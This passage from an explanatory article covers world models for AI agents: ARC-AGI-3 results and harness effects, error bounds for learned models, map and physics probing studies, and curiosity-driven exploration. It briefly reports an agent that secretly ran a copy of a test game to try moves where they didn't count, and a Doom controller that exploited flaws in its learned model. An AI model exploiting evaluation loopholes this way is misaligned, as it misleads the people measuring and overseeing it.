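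With this help, GPT-5.5 finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58%. These games are easier than the ones where it had scored 0.43%, but that probably explains only part of such a large difference.

In one run of an older version of the set-up, the agent apparently started a second copy of the game and tried out moves there, where they didn't count. The copy was a perfect model of the environment, so the agent didn't have to write one. Rodionov closed this loophole and discarded the old results.

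### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Scores on the semi-private games then rose very quickly. Most of the figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The figures for the newest models in the standard set-up come from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, which reports the results the foundation released on 4 December.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
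| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Much smaller models that run without internet access have also improved. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its June competition prize to Tufa Labs for a system that plays by writing and running Python. The system is based on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model small enough to run locally. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%.

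The difference between the two columns of scores comes from the harness, the software around a model that determines what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it has. Better models and better memory both contributed a great deal to the scores. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, attributes GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% to the harness, but the best score also rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September in the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface.

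A third possible cause is training on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that companies can generate huge numbers of similar tasks, and suggests that this happened with the two earlier ARC tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour codes for ARC puzzles even though the prompt didn't mention them. Models trained this way would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game, but they might be worse at discovering rules in environments that look different.

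### Why memory made such a difference

A reasoning model produces private reasoning before each reply, and OpenAI's own products keep it available during a task. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness deleted this reasoning after every action in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not to the reasoning behind the moves.

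In the grid game, such a model would have a record of trying to enter the green square and not moving, but not of the two explanations it had considered or its plan to test one of them at the blue square, unless it had written these down. Without those notes, it would have to work out the game again before every move.

The harness also removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the limit allows about 42 screens. An agent that had pressed a button 50 moves earlier could no longer see the result, so it couldn't check a new theory against it.

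OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with "compaction", which summarises old parts of the conversation. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that it uses no provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation now reports scores both with and without such settings. This seems sensible, because the standard score also measures whether a model can decide what is worth writing down, while the score with provider-specific settings is closer to how people use the model.

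The scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* support OpenAI's explanation. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned before each move. With the provider's memory features, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Astra probably used much of the extra reasoning in the standard harness to recover what it had already worked out. With reasoning switched off, there should have been little private reasoning to keep, but the memory features still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so a better record of earlier observations probably matters too.

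### Symbolic notes and game-specific solvers

Models had also become better at writing down what they learned. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra went further and invented a compact notation for each game. In a game with extendable mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The first number in each instruction identifies a mechanism by its colour. In another game, it recorded the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing.

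These notes specify the state, the effect of each action and a plan, which the models lacked in May, and they carry over from one move to the next. ARC Prize describes them as shorthand rather than a full programming language, so they are less formal than Rodionov's Python models. Astra had to work out the consequences itself because neither main set-up let it run code.

With its memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to still need much more exploration than people even after it could complete the games. But Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

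The foundation also tested Astra in a third harness, which let it run its own code. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with its observations, so Astra had built most of the loop by itself.

### Does the model have to be a program?

Rodionov's first system combined several ideas, so its success didn't show which of them helped. For Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, he compared four versions on the 25 public games:

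- The agent describes the game in words.
- It also has to maintain a program that simulates the game.
- It also receives regular requests to simplify that program.
- It also has to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, with ready-made programs for checking this.

All four versions could run Python whenever they wanted, so they differed only in what the agent had to maintain.

The version with exact checking always came first, though sometimes narrowly, and it used far more resources. Requiring a program without checking it didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.5, agents that only had to describe the game in words did better than those that also had to maintain a program. Using a more capable model often made more difference than any of these requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, even the version that only had to describe the game in words completed every level, with 41% fewer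 actions than the human baseline.

The same model scored 13.3% on these games in the official harness and 38.3% with better memory. Being able to save files and run short programs seems to have helped it greatly, whether or not it had to write a complete simulator.

Other results also favour a full record and few special tools. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes the harness in which Astra wrote its maze programs. The harness saves everything the agent has seen and done in a log, which the agent can search with code. The log alone raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 by 18 points, while tools for writing notes added little. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its small model worse. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by contrast, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) required models to write each game's rules as a program and test it. They reached 99% with Claude models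 and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, though they replayed low-scoring games at a stronger setting and kept the better result.

An agent needs a record of what happened and a way to test its ideas against that record. Writing the complete world model as a program makes the test exact, which helps weaker agents most. Stronger agents can often manage with a description and a few short programs, at least in small games.

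All of these systems work out the states, dynamics and goal of an unfamiliar environment, which people once had to write down for them. They often need less experience than a person does. As ARC Prize acknowledges, the environments make this easier because they are small, have a definite goal, and always give the same result for the same action in the same state.

### What stops the loop in open environments

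If noise makes a door open on four pushes out of five, a deterministic program can reproduce 200 recorded pushes only by storing a list of the results. A useful program has to give a probability, as PoE-World's programs do, but then one failed push doesn't prove the program wrong. Even when the program is right, three pushes in a row fail 0.8% of the time. The robot therefore needs several failures to detect a mistake, not just one as in the grid game.

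Models can be written as programs even when the data are noisy. Case and Danger used a version of their program without neural networks to recover known equations in physics, biology and business from a small number of noisy measurements. But the measurements came as a few named quantities, so much of what to model was already decided.

Hidden state makes a program harder to check, because the checker needs a transition's starting state to replay it. In a card game, a program can guess the missing cards because the deck is finite and the rules specify how it was dealt. A doctor's records don't come with a list of everything that might be wrong with a patient, and a program that can add a hidden cause for each unexpected result will fit any record.

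The game NetHack has fixed rules, but much depends on chance, and the player can't see most of the dungeon, which is different in each game. PRO-LONG's log helped there too, raising the score to as much as 2.2 times that of the same agent without a log. But its best single NetHack run reached only 25.7%, while PRO-LONG scored 97.4% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Fable 5 and two attempts. NetHack is also much longer, so chance and hidden state probably don't explain the whole gap.

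Outside games, it is often unclear what counts as a match between a prediction and the result. Two photographs of the same closed door differ in thousands of pixels, and two polite refusals from a customer may share no words. Someone, or some learned system, has to decide which differences matter before a checker can compare the two. Rodionov notes that exact matching can waste effort on irrelevant visual details even in ARC-AGI-3, where each cell has one of only 16 values.

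Finally, an ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't change until the agent acts. Rodionov's first system took up to 48 hours on difficult games, which stayed the same while it rewrote its program. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on these games but sold nothing when it ran five real businesses, in a trial that lasted 77 hours in total.

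## How errors in a learned model affect planning

A model learned from camera images, or from a few hundred attempts to open a door, will almost always be slightly wrong, although a program that reproduces every screen of a small game may be exactly right. Some errors do no harm while others ruin a plan, and measuring how well the model predicts often doesn't show which kind it makes.

### Compounding errors and the simulation lemma

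Each prediction in a rollout starts from the previously predicted state. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a rollout never recovers from a wrong step. Then a 15-step rollout, the length Dreamer uses, is entirely right about 86% of the time. A 50-step rollout is entirely right about 60% of the time, and a 300-step one about 5%.

Real errors can behave better or worse than this. If the predicted robot is a centimetre too far left, the door frame may push it back into line. But when a neural network receives its own slightly wrong output, that input is unlike its training data, so its next error may be larger. This is probably one reason scenes in Genie 4 drift.

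The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how wrong a model can be about the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it in this form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

- V^π(s) is the value of state s under policy π in the real environment, and V̂^π(s) is its value according to the model.
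- ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step.
- ε_T is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, added up over all possible next states. If a door opens 80% of the time and the model predicts 79%, the error is 0.02, because the model is off by 0.01 for "opens" and by 0.01 for "stays shut".
- 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It is also the highest possible value, since no step earns more than 1.

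The total error from wrong rewards grows linearly with the horizon, because each step adds its own error. Transition errors make it grow with the square of the horizon, because a wrong transition can happen at any step and then affects all the rewards after it.

With perfect reward predictions and ε_T = 0.02, the lemma allows an error of 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.99, it allows 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no limit at all. Lobel and Parr found that the lemma overcounts, since it keeps adding new errors to rollouts that have already gone wrong. They calculated instead how much of the probability the model still places correctly, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. This gives a smaller limit:

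1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The allowed errors are now about 0.83 and 50. No general limit can be lower, because the error reaches it in one simple environment. In that environment, a robot earns 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step that it breaks down for good. With γ = 0.99, the robot's value is about 50 under the model instead of 100.

A planning agent chooses the policy with the highest estimated value in its model. If each estimate is off by at most some limit, the chosen policy can be worse than the truly best one by up to twice that limit, because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one.

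These are worst cases, and ε_T counts the model's largest error even if it concerns a room the robot never enters. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) includes a more informative version for a fixed number of steps:

V^π − V̂^π ≤ Σ E[ | E_P V̂(s′) − E_P̂ V̂(s′) | ]

The sum runs over the steps. The outer E is an average over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in the real environment. The expression inside it contains two estimates of the next state's value, one using the true dynamics P and the other using the model's dynamics P̂. An error about a lamp's colour adds nothing to the sum if the colour doesn't affect the value, and neither does an error about a staircase the policy never uses.

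### Why a model that predicts well can plan badly

MuZero's model was less accurate for sequences of actions that its policy rarely chose. Such errors become a problem when planning sends an agent somewhere new. If the parcel robot knows only the main corridor and wrongly predicts that the back stairs are faster, more trips along the corridor won't correct the prediction. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a form of the simulation lemma with one term for the model's error on the recorded data and another for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the new one. More data from the old policy reduces only the first term.

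In 2012, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that fitting a model once to a fixed set of data can lead to poor policies even if the model fits those data well. They proposed running the newest policy, adding the results to the earlier data, fitting the model again and repeating. If some available model fits all the collected data well, this eventually leads to a good policy, even if none of the models is exactly right. For example, a robot whose model wrongly favours the stairs over the corridor would try the stairs, discover the mistake and go back to the corridor.

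Planning also tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 5, and the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. If the planner searches 10,000 such plans, the highest estimate rises to about 8.9, but the agent still gets 5. When plans differ in their real value, a more thorough search can therefore lead to a worse choice.

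Ha and Schmidhuber saw an extreme case of this in their Doom experiment. When the model's predictions contained little randomness, the controller survived for about 2,100 time steps in the predicted game but only about 190 in the real one, roughly as long as an agent that acted at random. It had learned to move in a way that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting. Adding randomness to the predictions made this trick unreliable, but too much made the controller worse in both games.

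Even on familiar states, a model with smaller prediction errors can be worse for planning, for example if it predicts the wallpaper correctly but the light on a locked door incorrectly. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch in 2020, because the model's training objective differs from the agent's. In simulated control tasks, they found that a model's accuracy was often only weakly related to the reward an agent earned by planning with it. They also altered the weights of a model of a pole balanced on a cart, which made planning with it much worse but hardly changed its prediction accuracy. Training a model on rewards and values, as MuZero does, reduces the mismatch.

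### Ensembles, short rollouts and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of models that learn from the same or overlapping data but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so an agent can use the differences to detect unfamiliar situations. If five models all give a door an 80% chance of opening, the door itself is probably unreliable, but if their estimates range from 10% to 95%, the agent probably needs more data.

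In 2018, Kurtland Chua and colleagues planned with ensembles of neural networks. On a simulated running robot, their method needed an eighth as much data as a leading model-free method. But training several networks takes more computation, and networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. If the door fails on the same day each week but the records leave out the day, all five networks may predict a one-in-seven chance of failure every day.

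Short rollouts limit how far errors can build up. In a method that Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019, the agent starts each rollout from a state it has visited in the real environment and often stops after only a few steps. With a 1% error rate per step, a five-step rollout has no errors about 95% of the time. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a model-free method did after three million. But a five-step rollout ends long before a forty-step delivery does, so the agent has to rely on a learned value, which can also be wrong, for everything after the fifth step.

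A pessimistic agent also lowers the predicted reward of actions it knows little about. Tianhe Yu and colleagues (2020) used the formula

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates the model's error from the ensemble's predictions, and λ determines how cautious the agent is. The same adjustment can be applied to whole plans. Suppose the corridor has a predicted value of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while the back stairs have a predicted value of 9 and an uncertainty of 3. If λ is 1, the adjusted values are 7.5 for the corridor and 6 for the stairs, so the robot takes the corridor. If λ is 0.2, they are 7.9 and 8.4, so it takes the stairs.

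Pessimism matters most for an agent that must learn from recordings and can't test its plans. But if the stairs really are better, the cautious robot never finds out. Stern and Juba's safe planning rules have the same drawback, but they guarantee that the permitted plans will work. Pessimism, by contrast, relies on u, which is only an estimate, and on λ, which someone has to choose, often without being able to try different settings in the real environment. Yang counts the need for pessimism, unstable training and sensitivity to settings among the drawbacks of learning from fixed data. Yang proposes that agents do most of their learning in a world model but return to the real world from time to time to test the policy and correct the model.

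### Routes without a consistent map

Learned models are usually tested on how well they predict data they weren't trained on. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can do well on such a test without capturing how the world works. In the paper's example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

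For a more realistic test, "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" generated routes between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route was a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Three transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, learned to predict the next direction. One trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and the third on random routes.

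All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and the first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations. A linear readout of its internal numbers identified the current intersection in 91% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks had a consistent map. If two routes to the same destination have reached the same intersection, the same continuations should be possible from there. If the routes have reached different intersections, a network should recognise continuations that are possible from only one of them. The researchers also added detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's turn with another legal one that still let it reach the destination.

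| Training routes | Same place treated as the same | Differences between places found | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Even the map that the researchers reconstructed from the third network's routes had streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. They then took correct routes and added random mistakes at the same rate as the network's. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so a few random mistakes don't explain the errors in the network's map.

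Shortest routes rarely show what to do after a wrong turn, which is the same coverage problem the parcel robot has with the back stairs. The third network had the most training data, but the number of routes probably mattered less than the kind. The second network was as large as the third and trained on about ten times as many routes as the first, yet it handled detours no better than the first. Similarly, an Othello network trained on random games tracked the board much more consistently than one trained on championship games.

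### Orbits without the law of gravity

Another way to test a network is to see how it learns something new from a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor, although the task should have been easy if it had already inferred the masses and distances. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's outputs, and it found a different wrong law for each of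 five samples of solar systems. One of these, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), doesn't depend on the distance at all. When the program searched the outputs of a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing in the input showed that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Using simpler simulated orbits, they made three changes:

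- The network received coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- During training, they added noise to the past positions, so that the network learned to cope with its own errors. Without the noise, predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew away.
- They showed the network only the last two positions, which are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving.

With all three changes, a linear readout of the network's internal numbers recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. When the network received 100 past positions instead, the readout recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. This second network predicted future positions better than the first.

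Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's laws, so they supplied part of the answer themselves. They also showed only that the force can be read out of the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use such knowledge in a new task.

Fitting an ellipse is a good way to predict an undisturbed orbit. But if a spacecraft fires its engine, a single ellipse fitted to its positions before and after the burn will be wrong, while a law about forces will still hold. A planning agent faces the same problem because it needs to predict the effects of its own actions.

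### Testing video models against physics

Testing a video model is harder because people usually can't look up an object's position or weight in it. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, only 6 of 163 systems let users query the state of objects or physical parameters while the system is running. Researchers therefore have to measure these properties in the generated video.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (*PhysResponse*, 2026) gave ten video models an initial image and a description that specified gravity, friction and initial speed. They ran a physics simulator with many values for these quantities and found the ones that best matched the movement in each video. Even the best model, MiniMax-H3, had a typical gravity error of 73.5%, compared with 3.6% when they applied the same method to physically correct videos. They asked MiniMax-H3 for the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², and it produced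 a video that matched 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than the Earth's. For all ten models, changing the requested gravity had almost no consistent effect on the result.

The researchers also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, only the faster of two sliding books tips a can onto a shelf. No model got both outcomes right in more than 42% of the pairs that could be judged. Common image-similarity scores did not reflect these failures. A video that repeated the first image scored better than all ten models, because most of each scene never moves.

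In *PhysResponse*, as in Lambert's experiments, a model's accuracy was often a poor guide to its usefulness. In 929 of 2,385 gravity measurements, a model got gravity badly wrong but the event right. That may be good enough for a robot that only needs to know whether a can will fall. Training one model further on simulated videos reduced its gravity error from 95% to 69%, so unsuitable training data probably explain part of the error.

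*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 40 experiments that can be judged without knowing the scale of the scene. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees rises to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed. The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100. All eight scored above 93 at showing water settle to the same level in connected vessels. They averaged only 26.6 on free fall, although every free-fall video passed the check for visual consistency.

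Small score differences between models mean little in this test, because its automatic scores ranked two videos in the same order as a human judge in 52% of cases, while two human judges agreed in 57%. Both studies tested general video generators, which follow text prompts, so their results are weaker evidence about models like Dreamer's or V-JEPA 2, which learn to predict the effects of an agent's actions. Neither study tested whether a plan based on the predictions would work.

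### Why a capable agent must have learned a model

From the taxi and orbit experiments, one might conclude that an AI system can do very well without a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this is impossible for agents that are good at many different long tasks. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, its dynamics never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
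- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- Its goals can have up to n stages, such as reaching one state and then another, and can include alternatives. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An observer can then work out the environment's dynamics from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

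|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P on the right is the true probability P(s′ | s, a).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the parcel robot can choose between two goals, and its first action commits it to one. It achieves the first goal if the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes, and the second if the door opens more than k times. If the door opens 80% of the time, a competent robot picks "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching near k = 80. The observer can estimate the probability from the switching point without looking inside the robot.

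For this door, with n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the true probability. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the door jams once in a thousand pushes, the error can be up to 0.005, five times the true probability, so the robot may have learned nothing about jams. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that optimize only the result of their next action need not have learned a model.

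The method was tested on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the theorem requires δ to be below one half. Flipping a coin between the two bets always gives at least half the best possible chance of success, so an agent with δ = 0.5 might have no information about the door.

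*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem, about changes in the environment instead of new goals. An agent that keeps doing well under a large enough range of changes must have learned approximately what causes what. Suppose the caretaker hangs up a sign whenever the door is locked. To plan in the building as it is, the robot only needs to know that the sign and the lock go together. If someone takes the sign down, the robot also needs to know that removing it won't unlock the door.

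These theorems are compatible with the experiments. The networks trained on shortest taxi routes don't meet the condition of broad competence, since they usually failed when 10% of their turns were detours. The network that handled detours best also had the most consistent map, as we would expect from the theorems.

The orbit experiment uses a different idea of a world model from that of Richens and colleagues. They count anything that gives approximately the right probabilities for the next state, even a huge table of transitions. The orbit network comes close to meeting that definition for undisturbed planets. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had found the masses, distances and forces behind the movements and could use them in a new task. No theorem about transition probabilities implies that. Richens and colleagues say that their result doesn't show how an agent uses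 its model, or whether the agent plans with it.

The theorem is also hard to use as a test of a particular agent, because the error limit depends on δ. Finding δ requires measuring how often the agent reaches many long goals in the real environment, which takes the kind of trials people hope to avoid by learning a model.

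## Gathering experience in costly, partly hidden and changing environments

More experience can correct a model's errors, but only if the agent tries the right things. A parcel robot that gets ten attempts a day has to choose them carefully. Some attempts may also break something, the robot often can't see everything that matters, and what it learned last month may no longer be true.

### Rewarding surprise

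The simplest way to make an agent explore is to reward it when its model is wrong. After each action, the agent receives

r = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖

where ŝ′ is the next state that the model predicted and s′ is the one that followed. Transitions that the model already predicts well earn nothing, so the agent moves on to others. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace this bonus to work by Schmidhuber in 1991.

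Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used a version of it in 54 simulated environments and gave the agents no other reward. In about 75% of the Atari games, the best version still collected more points than random play. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sends the player back to the start, which the model predicts well. The researchers suspect that the method works partly because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, which warehouses are not designed to do.

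The bonus fails when something is random. The best guess for the random lamp above the robot's door is always 0.5, halfway between green and red, so the squared error stays at 0.25. The bonus for a door that the model has learned to predict is 0. A robot rewarded for surprise would therefore stay in front of the lamp.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. One remedy is to predict only those features of an image that help to infer which action the agent took, which excludes a television that changes by itself. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this remedy fails once the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then cause the noise. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze, and the agent learned to find the exit much more slowly.

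Bhaskara and Wang instead subtract the error that training can't remove:

r = e(s, a) − c(s, a)

Here e is the model's current error, and c is a second network's estimate of the error that will eventually remain. For the lamp, both approach 0.25, so the bonus disappears. In a small grid world that mixed learnable and random transitions, the bonus produced a more accurate model in less time than rewarding raw error or rarely visited states. The grid world was deliberately very simple, so the result may not carry over to camera images.

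### Information gain and disagreement

A more principled bonus is the expected information gain, which measures how much an agent can expect to learn about the dynamics from one more observation:

I(s′; w | s, a) = H(s′ | s, a) − H(s′ | w, s, a)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and w is the unknown dynamics. The first term is the agent's current uncertainty about the next state, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the dynamics exactly. For the lamp, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For an untried door that is equally likely to be always locked or never locked, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

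Nobody can compute this exactly for a large neural network. Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, approximates it with an ensemble. Five small networks predict the next image in encoded form, and the bonus is the variance of their predictions μ₁, …, μ₅ around the mean μ̄:

D(s, a) = ¼ · Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

After a few looks at the lamp, the five guesses might range from 0.2 to 0.8. After a thousand looks, they are all close to 0.5, so the bonus fades even though the lamp is still just as unpredictable. A cautious planner uses the same disagreement to avoid unfamiliar situations, while Plan2Explore uses it to find them. Plan2Explore trains an exploration policy inside Dreamer's imagined rollouts, so the agent can head for a place it expects to be informative. An agent with the plain error bonus learns that a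 place is surprising only after visiting it.

Sekar and colleagues let agents explore 20 simulated control tasks for 3.5 million steps without task reward. They then supplied the reward and trained a policy only inside the learned model. Plan2Explore averaged 564 out of 1,000 points, compared with 489 for the error bonus and 342 for random actions. Dreamer, which received the task's reward throughout, averaged 695. But when Dreamer had learned only to make a simulated cheetah run forward, its model did not work for running backward or flipping, while Plan2Explore's model worked for all of these.

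More recent evidence suggests that disagreement has a smaller advantage over other rewards. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 exploration rewards, all with Dreamer-style world models. Rewards based on prediction did best overall, but no single reward did best everywhere. Across nine settings, the average gain was 19.8% with disagreement and 17.7% with plain prediction error. The difference might be larger in a noisier environment.

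Some rewards based on novelty had higher averages. Proto-RL, which rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has visited, averaged 25.8%. Never Give Up, which multiplies a state's novelty within the current episode by its novelty across all episodes, averaged 23.8%. Its clearest success was in Craftax, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. After five million steps of exploration without reward and 500,000 with it, the agent scored 15.8. An agent that had only the 500,000 steps with reward scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million such steps to catch up.

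Including exploration, the curious agent used 5.5 million steps, compared with 3.1 million without curiosity, so curiosity increased the total experience needed for a single task. It is worthwhile if the same exploration serves several tasks, or if steps with a reward are hard to collect because a person has to judge each one.

### Watching and experimenting

An agent needs experiments to answer some questions, however much it has observed. Suppose the parcel robot's door sticks on exactly those mornings when the heating is on. The heating might warp the door, or damp weather might both make the door swell and lead the caretaker to turn on the heating. Both explanations predict the same records, so observing another hundred mornings would provide no information gain about which is correct.

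Suppose the robot turns the heating off on a morning when the caretaker has turned it on, and lets the radiator cool. The door will open if the heating is the cause, but will still stick if the weather is. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the robot gains one full bit of information from the result, which settles the question.

In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the robot learns P(sticks | heating off) by watching and P(sticks | do(heating off)) by experimenting. "Do" means that the robot sets the heating itself, so the heating no longer depends on the weather. If the door sticks only some of the time, the robot needs to experiment over many mornings and should flip a coin to decide when to intervene.

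Watching would also be enough if the robot had a humidity sensor and the caretaker sometimes forgot the heating on a damp day. But then someone would have had to think of humidity when choosing what the robot records.

### How people and language models explore

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models explore. Its test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules. A player explores one world for as long as they like, without a score, and can reset it at any time. The player is then given one of three tasks: fill in a hidden part of the final picture, notice when one of the rules changes, or bring about a given arrangement.

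People scored 90.2%, and the best of the five original models, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, added later, scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% on planning but 19.8% on noticing changes. The comparison favors people, because the human score on each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores, while each model had a single attempt.

The five original models also explored differently:

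- Resetting and waiting each made up about an eighth of the different actions that people tried. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset at all in 31 of the 43 worlds.
- After a reset, people mostly repeated what they had just done, with a small variation. On a scale where 1 means an exact repetition, they averaged 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36.
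- People triggered 92.5% of a world's rules at least once, and the models between 69% and 83%.

Repeating a sequence of actions with one change is a controlled experiment, and so is waiting. In one world, Claude 4 Sonnet pressed the arrow keys, saw a blue square move, and concluded that the controls were reversed. During the test, the square also moved when nobody pressed anything. The model would probably have discovered this if it had waited a few turns before the test.

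Better exploration alone wouldn't bring agents up to human performance. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had each world's exact rules, and it still did much worse than people on all three tasks. So an agent also has to reason well with its model. The scores are probably out of date, since models newer than Opus 4.6 do far better on ARC-AGI-3.

### When attempts are slow or do harm

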